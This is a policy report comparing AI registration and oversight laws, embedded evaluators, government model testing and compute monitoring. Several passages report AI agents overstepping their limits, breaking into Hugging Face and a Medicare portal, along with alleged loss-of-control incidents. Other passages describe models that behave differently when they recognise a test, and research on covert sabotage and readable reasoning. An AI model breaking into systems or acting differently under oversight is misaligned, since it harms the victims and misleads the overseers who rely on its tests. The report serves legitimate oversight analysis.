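A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time, because companies are spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90 per cent intervals). The paper also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will grow every year.

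A fixed threshold can therefore be too low, because it covers many models that are no longer near the frontier, and also too high, because it misses newer models with abilities that once seemed alarming. Raising the threshold shortens the register but leaves more capable models off it, and lowering it does the opposite.

In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold, along with adding a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change. Tens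 of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

The threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning looked at a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, and their median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This rule would suit Hadfield's register, which is meant to inform officials about the systems they understand least. It would suit a licensing scheme much less well, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a rival trains a larger one. Corvane would also have to know the size of its competitors' largest runs, which they may keep secret.

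Governments can instead set a fixed threshold and update it often. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. The Kill Switch Act would allow faster changes by requiring the homeland security secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year. This would keep the law current, but it would also give one official more say over which companies it covers.

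### Four hard cases

The most urgent hard case is a model that may never leave the company that builds it, since the models involved in the worst incidents of 2026 included ones that OpenAI had not released. A compute test works well for such models because it can apply from the start of training. In California, Corvane becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take over the compute threshold, whether or not it plans to sell the model. California's narrow list of reportable incidents looks like a bigger gap than its definition of a frontier model. New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it could miss a model that Corvane built and ran entirely in Texas.

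The Kill Switch Act is weaker on this point. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover a similar incident. It probably wouldn't, because the bill applies to technology that a company makes available to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing.

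A company can also build on a model whose weights somebody else has published. If Corvane released the weights of its large model, another company could remove the safeguards with modest fine-tuning. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. California's definition also appears to exclude a company that does only modest fine-tuning, because the company itself must have used, or intend to use, the required amount of computing.

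The EU treats whoever modifies a model as its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Corvane's large model, a third is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047 would have set a similar threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the original training compute, so both rules would miss almost everyone who does it. Lower thresholds would cover thousands of harmless projects. Testing a modified model's capabilities would be the most accurate method, but an official would first have to find the model among all the others on the internet.

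Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, weakens compute thresholds further. Suppose Corvane's small model learned from a trillion tokens that the large model wrote. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating the text would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Under a recital in the EU's Act, the computation used to generate training data counts toward a model's total, but adding it brings the small model to only 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold. That total leaves out the much larger amount of computation used to train the large model.

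New York's original law explicitly covered distillation. According to JD Supra, it applied to a smaller model with capabilities similar to those of the larger model used to train it, if the computing cost more than $5 million. California's law had no such provision, and New York lost its own when it adopted California's definition. That loss looks like a mistake, because although the rule would be hard to enforce against a developer that secretly copies a competitor's model, it would at least have applied to companies that distil their own.

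The last case is a modest model that a user runs for a very long time. Suppose a customer has Corvane's medium model try a hard problem 10,000 times, writing a million tokens each time, and keeps the best answer. This takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one nine-thousandth of the compute Corvane used for training, and training thresholds count none of it. A capability test can also miss the resulting ability if the testers try each problem only a few times.

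*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limits on the computation used to train and run AI systems, with standard ways to measure and report both. The limits are meant to prevent the creation of AI that surpasses humans, which is a more ambitious aim than deciding which systems to register. If registration depended on computation during use, officials would have to distinguish a popular chatbot, which uses a vast amount of computation to answer simple questions from millions of people, from one system working on a single task for weeks.

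Official designation could in principle handle all of these cases, because officials can consider anything relevant. But they can only designate models they have heard of, and a government is least likely to know about internal, modified and distilled models. Designation therefore works best as a supplement to a simple rule that automatically brings most large developers to the government's attention.

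### Regulating the company

Because of these difficulties, some writers have given up on defining dangerous models and propose regulating the companies that make them. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, February 2025) already discussed developer-focused rules, because efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining compute thresholds. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach and suggests triggers such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development.

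The argument for regulating whole companies is strongest for large companies with many models. Once the law covers Corvane as a whole, officials no longer need to decide whether each internal prototype, distilled version or new round of training crosses a threshold. Many of the relevant safeguards are also company-wide. The same security team protects the weights of every model, and the same managers decide whether a worrying test should continue. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls and reserves as well as its individual loans. In the incidents of 2026, a company-level duty would have applied to OpenAI whatever the size of the models involved.

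Current state laws depend only partly on a company's finances. They apply only if the company has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and its revenue then determines how much they require. A company could avoid these laws, whatever its revenue, by keeping every model just below the compute threshold. A test based only on spending would close that gap and would also cover a well-funded start-up with no sales. It would need careful accounting rules, since a company could describe AI research as ordinary software work or move it to a subsidiary. California's law addresses the use of subsidiaries by including affiliates.

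A law that covers companies based on their spending or revenue would miss a small company with a dangerous model. The California Legislature found that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. That may happen soon, because the compute needed for a given ability has fallen quickly. Such a law would also miss an open-weight model that a dozen people had modified, as would the current compute thresholds.

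Company size is nevertheless a reasonable main test for registration and monitoring, with training compute as an alternative test. Both are fairly easy to check, and a harmless company covered by mistake faces some paperwork and some unwelcome visits. They are much poorer grounds for refusing a licence or ordering a shutdown, because a company's revenue doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous. To use those powers, a government has to measure what the model can do.

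## Which laws already require registration, and what they record

Several governments now keep official records of AI developers or models, but the American and European laws require much less information than the register proposed in *AI Model Registries* (2024), the most detailed published design. The paper is a useful standard for comparison because it gives a reason for collecting each item.

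### The 2024 design

McKernon, Hadfield and two colleagues developed the design with help from Cuéllar and O'Reilly, so it is in effect the 2023 proposal worked out in detail. The register would let officials follow what the strongest models can do and what risks they pose, tell which models a given law applies to, and base new laws on evidence. Running it would also give public servants technical knowledge that is now concentrated in companies. The form would include only questions that serve at least one of these four purposes.

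Corvane would file before deploying a model. It would report the model's size, training compute and test results, where the training data came from, and whether it was publishing the weights. It would also outline the model's design, the hardware it had used, the model's purpose and how it would watch for misuse after release. Under the proposal, developers would report information they already have and would not have to run new tests for the government.

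The government would run the register itself and keep the entries confidential, partly to protect trade secrets. Publishing descriptions of training methods could also help someone build a similar model without the knowledge or tools to do so safely, and encourage competitors to race each other.

The authors would enforce the register mainly by allowing customers to use only registered models, and secondarily by fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover. Customers can only check a model if the government publishes at least a list of registered ones, so the register could not be completely secret. This method works better against missing entries than false ones. A phone maker can see that Corvane has registered its model, but it cannot tell whether Corvane left an alarming test result off the form. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens face a stricter system,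 in which inspectors confirm what each laboratory has filed and officials check the backgrounds of key staff.

### Two records in the European Union

The EU's AI Act creates two separate records, only one of which covers frontier models. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model meeting the test for "high impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing well in advance, so the duty can begin before training has finished. Corvane would have to notify the Commission about its medium model, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

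The notice must show that the model meets the test, which for most developers means giving an estimate of training compute. Corvane could argue in the same notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission could accept or reject the argument.

A notice of this kind contains little information, but officials can ask for more. Corvane must keep technical documents on the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing and energy use, and must give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. For a model with systemic risk, the documents must also describe how Corvane tested it. The EU can therefore get most of what McKernon and colleagues want on the register, but the company holds it until an official asks. The Commission avoids storing trade secrets it may never need, but in an emergency officials would start with only a compute estimate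 and have to request the rest.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The second record is a database of "high-risk" systems, which the Act mostly defines by what people use them for. These include systems for screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding asylum claims. Whoever puts such a system on the market must enter it in the database first. McKernon and colleagues describe this database as primarily a contact directory, although registrants must also state the system's purpose and briefly describe its data and logic. Anyone can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border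 control go into a section that only officials can see.

If a recruitment firm built a hiring tool on Corvane's large model, the firm would register the tool, but Corvane would not have to register anything. A frontier model used only for its developer's own research would not appear in the database. The EU has also postponed its main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the database contains little information about the industry.

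### China's filings

China announced a national algorithm register in 2021 and extended it in 2022 and 2023. It covers services that generate content and services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to McKernon and colleagues, providers file a self-assessment and basic facts such as their name and the field in which they use the algorithm. They must file within ten working days of launch.

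China has a stricter process for public chatbots. Rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also reviews the service and expects the provider to complete the process before launch. Although the rules describe a filing, it works much like a deployment licence, because a company that cannot complete it cannot open its service to the public without legal risk.

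China also comes closest to using customers to enforce the register. The regulator publishes the names and filing numbers of approved services. A business that builds an app on one of these models must display the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page, and may have to register the app with a local office. The business therefore has a strong reason to choose a filed model. Fines under the algorithm rules stop at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large technology company, so the power to suspend a service matters much more.

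The Chinese register provides weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities than its procedures suggest. McKernon and colleagues think its main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. The generative AI rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a company wouldn't have to file for an internal research agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

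### New York's register

New York has both a register and reporting duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

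The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This formally makes registration a condition of lawful operation, and it applies during development as well as after release.

The statement would record comparatively little. Corvane would give its business names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts who can answer official questions. If it were privately held, it would also list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, and some former owners from the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more. Corvane would renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the details changed materially or it transferred ownership of the model. The state will publish the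 names of the companies that have filed, but not their contacts.

The statute doesn't require Corvane to name any of its models in the statement. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but neither the statement nor the public report that accompanies a new model has to give the training compute. Officials in New York could therefore know who owns Corvane and whom to contact, but not which of its models the law covers, if they had only its filings. The office in charge may add questions to the form, and it would be sensible to ask for training compute first.

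The penalty for failing to file is also small. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or false information goes uncorrected, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs, which registered companies must cover together. If Corvane had annual revenue of $10 billion and ignored the register for all of 2027, the daily penalties would total $365,000, or about 19 minutes' revenue. The maximum EU fine for a company of that size would be $300 million.

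The attorney general might be able to seek larger penalties. If a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires, she can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement could plausibly count as such a document, but a court would have to decide. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

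Careless drafting could also cause trouble. The daily penalties apply to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The intended meaning is fairly clear, though a company facing a penalty would probably argue that the term is undefined.

### What New York's reports would add

The state learns more from developers' reports than from the register. When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the results of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. According to the compliance guide *New York RAISE Act*, current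 guidance requires the summary within 30 days of the quarter's end. An assessment made at the start of January could therefore reach officials at the end of April.

Corvane would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one had happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Corvane would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a victim such as Hugging Face could write to the office. The office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to read those from the public.

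The law's definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, which news reports tend to emphasise. The New York State Senate's text uses the same four categories as California's SB 53. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the third is loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

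The Medicare breach would probably not qualify, so New York's 72-hour deadline might never have applied. Nobody died, the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe, and the published accounts don't show the agent deceiving OpenAI. If the law had clearly covered the breach, New York's deadline would have cut OpenAI's silence from at least 29 days to three, and California's would have cut it to 15. Either deadline would have helped, so the gap in the definition is a bigger problem than the difference between the deadlines.

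The required incident report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but it does not have to include the model's name or an official identifier. This is another weakness, because officials would find it hard to tell whether three reports about break-ins concerned one model or three. McKernon and colleagues wanted a register closely tied to incident reports to address this problem.

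All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalties of $1 million and $3 million apply only to large developers, so smaller ones risk little by not reporting. For example, a well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a model above the threshold, fail to report a serious incident and face no fine under that section.

Reports of incidents and internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials can share them with other government bodies. From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that aggregates the incidents without naming the companies. The Act does not require the office to publish that report.

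The offices that will read the filings and enforce the law are very new. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November, the attorney general announced a second office to lead enforcement (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that it was still looking for lawyers in late November.

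A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Its work could give state officials a way to question what companies tell them, which the register alone does not provide.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not create a register, so Corvane would not have to register itself or its models with the state just because it had started training. It would have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal risks. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority to an imminent danger to life. The state keeps the incident reports and summaries confidential.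 A large developer that breaks these rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers, with requirements similar to California's and independent audits of compliance. An auditor should be able to check whether Corvane did what it promised, a check that California and New York largely lack. New York's officials, for example, will read the company's own account of its risks. The audits' value will depend on how much access the auditors get and who chooses them.

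Crowell & Moring argue that the three laws together have created a de facto national standard for reporting on safety and serious incidents. This is fair, because a company that can meet New York's reporting deadline can usually meet California's. There is no comparable standard for registration, which only New York has adopted in this form.

The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace differing state rules. New York has prepared for part of that change by allowing DIGIT to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, provided that companies send the state copies. This resembles the mutual recognition that McKernon and colleagues recommend between countries, so that a developer doesn't have to describe the same model differently for each government.

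### The federal government

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers whose models had both civilian and military uses would have to notify the government of models above the threshold of 10^26 operations and report their training plans, security measures, who held the weights and the results of relevant safety tests. No existing model had reached the threshold when McKernon and colleagues published their design in September 2024.

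That same month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have told the bureau about covered training runs under way and any they planned for the next six months, and then had 30 days to answer its questions. Under this rule, the government would have learned of Corvane's large model before training began, which New York's current form does not guarantee.

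President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. That removed the instruction behind the proposed rule, and no federal duty of this kind exists now.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary access to models before their release, but creates no duty to file anything. Officials who test a working model may learn things that its developer missed and that no registration form could show. Because the order centres on the period before release, it gives officials little help with an agent that a company uses internally and never means to release.

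Outsiders cannot tell which models the scheme covers, because the benchmark for choosing them is classified. There appears to be no public count of the models developers have submitted under the order, so outsiders also cannot judge how well the scheme is working.

### The schemes side by side

The table separates New York's register from its reporting duties because they have different contents and penalties. Dashes mark details of the Illinois law that The Paypers' summary leaves out.

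| Scheme | Who files, and when | What officials receive | Who can read it | Largest stated penalty | Kind of scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice of systemic risk | Developers, within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that they will | Evidence that the model meets the test; technical documents on request | Commission; the public may see a list of models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Register of models |
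| EU high-risk database | Providers, before putting a system on the market; main rules postponed | Contacts, purpose and a short description | Mostly public | 3% of turnover or €15 million, usually whichever is higher | Register of systems by use |
| China's filings | Providers of public services, at or before launch | Basic facts and a self-assessment; a security assessment for chatbots | Regulator; the public sees a list | 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules; suspension of the service | Register, close to licensing for chatbots |
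| New York disclosure statement | Large frontier developers, by 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | State; the public sees a list of companies | $1,000 a day | Register of companies |
| New York reports | Frontier developers, within 72 hours of discovering an incident; large ones also report quarterly | Incidents and internal risks | State agencies | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers | Reporting duty |
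| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, within 15 days of discovering an incident; large ones also report quarterly | Incidents and internal risks | State agencies | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Reporting duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, from early 2027 | Similar to California, with independent audits | – | – | Reporting duty with audits |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers of very large models, from 2023 until January 2025 | Training plans, security and test results | Federal government | No longer in force | Reporting duty, now revoked |
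| June 2026 order | Developers who choose to take part, before release | Access to the model | Federal agencies | None | Neither |

The EU's notice is the closest of these schemes to the 2024 design, because it covers individual frontier models and lets officials obtain most of the same facts. China's filings have the most effect in practice on whether a company can operate, but they serve a different purpose. New York's law has the strongest wording of the American schemes, though its register lists companies, with their owners and telephone numbers.

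### Evidence of compliance

The best published figures come from China, where the Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total shows that many companies do file, but not how many operated without filing, how many the regulator turned away or whether the assessments were accurate.

There appear to be no published figures on how many developers have notified the European Commission on time, late or not at all. The AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the rules, so one of these models could be missing from even a complete public list without its developer having broken the law.

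No company can miss New York's registration deadline before 1 January 2027. After that, journalists should easily be able to spot a missing name by comparing the public list with the handful of companies known to train very large models. California's first yearly summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will combine the reports and leave out company names, so it may show that some incidents were reported to the state but not which company reported late.

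Researchers could measure how often clinical trial sponsors broke their reporting rules because the trial database is public. Nobody outside government could do the same for most of these AI schemes, because their important entries are confidential. There are good reasons to keep security measures and training methods secret, but not whether or when a company filed. If governments published those two facts for each required filing, outsiders could check compliance without learning anything useful about how to build or steal a model.

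## How a government would monitor AI development and use

A register contains only what developers report. Officials need access to a company or its models to check its entry. To find a developer that never registered, they need evidence from someone else, such as a victim, a cloud company or a chip seller. Most ways of getting this access or evidence are still voluntary or only proposed.

### Reports and audits

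Incident reports require the least effort from the government, because Corvane does the work and officials need no access to its systems. They reveal only failures that the company, a victim or a member of the public has noticed.

Incident reports become more useful as they accumulate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, but an office that had received reports of even a quarter of those incidents as they happened would have known where to inspect.

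An independent auditor compares a company's records and practices with a standard, or with the company's own promises. If Corvane's register entry states that its staff tested the large model for help with biological weapons, an auditor can ask for the results, find out which version they tested and interview the people who ran the tests. This requires access to documents, staff and often the model itself. An audit usually covers a fixed period, so it can miss problems that start later. Auditors also can't check companies that the authority doesn't know about.

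Auditors also lack an established standard for how deeply to investigate. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an attempt by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to create one. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the institute in January 2026. Its framework, written with 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance and requires deep access for an audit to be credible. These levels would help officials distinguish a quick document review from a thorough investigation, since a company could call either one an audit.

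### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, ideally with the same access as an employee. The evaluator can see unreleased models, their training data and alerts from internal monitoring tools. The early warnings about OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 were in internal material of this kind.

METR's review of Anthropic is the best evidence that inside access is worth having. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval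 of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, none of which would have appeared in a register that lists models only at deployment.

METR also checked the risk report that Anthropic had published in August against a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report understated how much the company's work was speeding up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Officials who had only the company's filing would have had no reason to ask whether the models had crossed it.

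Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepts this drawback, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing the evidence to officials in confidence. If METR had been working for a government, officials could have read the redacted evidence.

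McCandlish describes that review as separate from the promises the companies made in September. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would also give them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

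Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give the outside evaluator METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so Anthropic seems to have accepted less control than it wanted.

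OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the length of those two projects. The blogger thezvi describes the terms of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's arrangements.

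| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays for the work; early stage |
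| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to freely |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader second study still under discussion |
| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
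| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded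 evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the work over time.

None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi identifies as a bigger gap for regulators. The projects may produce good research on how models behave, but a government would still need someone else to check whether OpenAI had done what its filings claimed.

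Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, though with only one evaluator. It compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is a little generous, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its examiner, METR, and no law obliges it to keep METR there. Neither company's scheme counts as monitoring as defined here, because the evaluators don't act for a government. A law could change that by giving the authority the right to appoint the evaluators and read their unredacted findings.

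Evaluators' finances can also compromise their independence. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

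A public authority with full access would still struggle to find enough qualified people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

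### Government tests before release

A government can also test models itself. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI describes its agreements with that centre and its British counterpart as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

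Government testers can find abilities that a developer has missed or understated, especially in subjects such as weapons, where they may know more than the company. The testers need to be able to use the model, preferably with its safeguards off. Testing before release does not cover models that a company never intends to release, and officials learn little from it about what happens after customers connect a released model to new tools.

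Even with access to a model, testers can't be sure what a result means. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research as saying that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. The attack on Hugging Face involved agents working together, the kind of behaviour that current tests predict worst.

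Some models recognise when they are being tested, and joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A test that reveals a dangerous capability is therefore stronger evidence than one that does not. A model that helps a tester plan an attack is able to do so, but one that refuses or fails might still help outside a test.

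Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this may reveal an intention that the answer does not. Evaluators can rely on it only while people can read it and it reflects what the model is doing. If it becomes less readable, they lose one of their few ways to tell whether a model is behaving well or only appearing to. Apollo's work at OpenAI includes studying whether the reasoning behind sabotage would be detectable.

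Keeping the test questions secret from developers is easier. MINT Research describes tests in which the evaluator runs secret questions on a company's model without either side handing its material to the other. In one such arrangement, Google can't see the evaluator's questions. For a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute. Governments could use the same technique for classified tests, though a model could still recognise that it is being tested.

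### What a large training run looks like from outside

Officials need to know which company to contact before they can send an auditor or ask for a model to test. But a developer they have never heard of may leave physical evidence if it trains a large enough model.

Consider a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

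work of one chip in one day ≈ 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP

chip-days for the whole run ≈ 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million

With 30,000 chips, the run would take about 96 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 42 megawatts continuously for three months, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes use. Someone has to make and sell the chips, construct a building for them and connect it to the grid.

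*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for monitoring compute partly because chips are physical objects that officials can count, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. Very few companies can make the chips. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics chips used in data centres.

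Fine-tuning leaves a much smaller trace. A developer who fine-tunes a model with 1 per cent of the original compute needs only 300 chips over the same 96 days. One server with eight chips would finish a smaller job of 10^21 FLOP in less than four days, and thousands of ordinary businesses have such a server.

Ordinary use takes even less compute. Corvane's large model, with 400 billion active parameters, needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens. At the same rate as before, one chip would take 33 minutes to do this, though a model of that size would have to be spread across several. Sastry and colleagues point out that all of a model's users together usually consume many times the compute used to train it. But officials can't tell from the total what any one user or agent is doing. Sastry and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every use of a model,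 which is partly why they want governments to watch development.

### Cloud customers, chips and data centres

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues found that a few of these companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held most of the data centres outside China that could train large models. The researchers propose that cloud companies verify the identities of their large customers, as banks do, and report very large computing jobs to a regulator.

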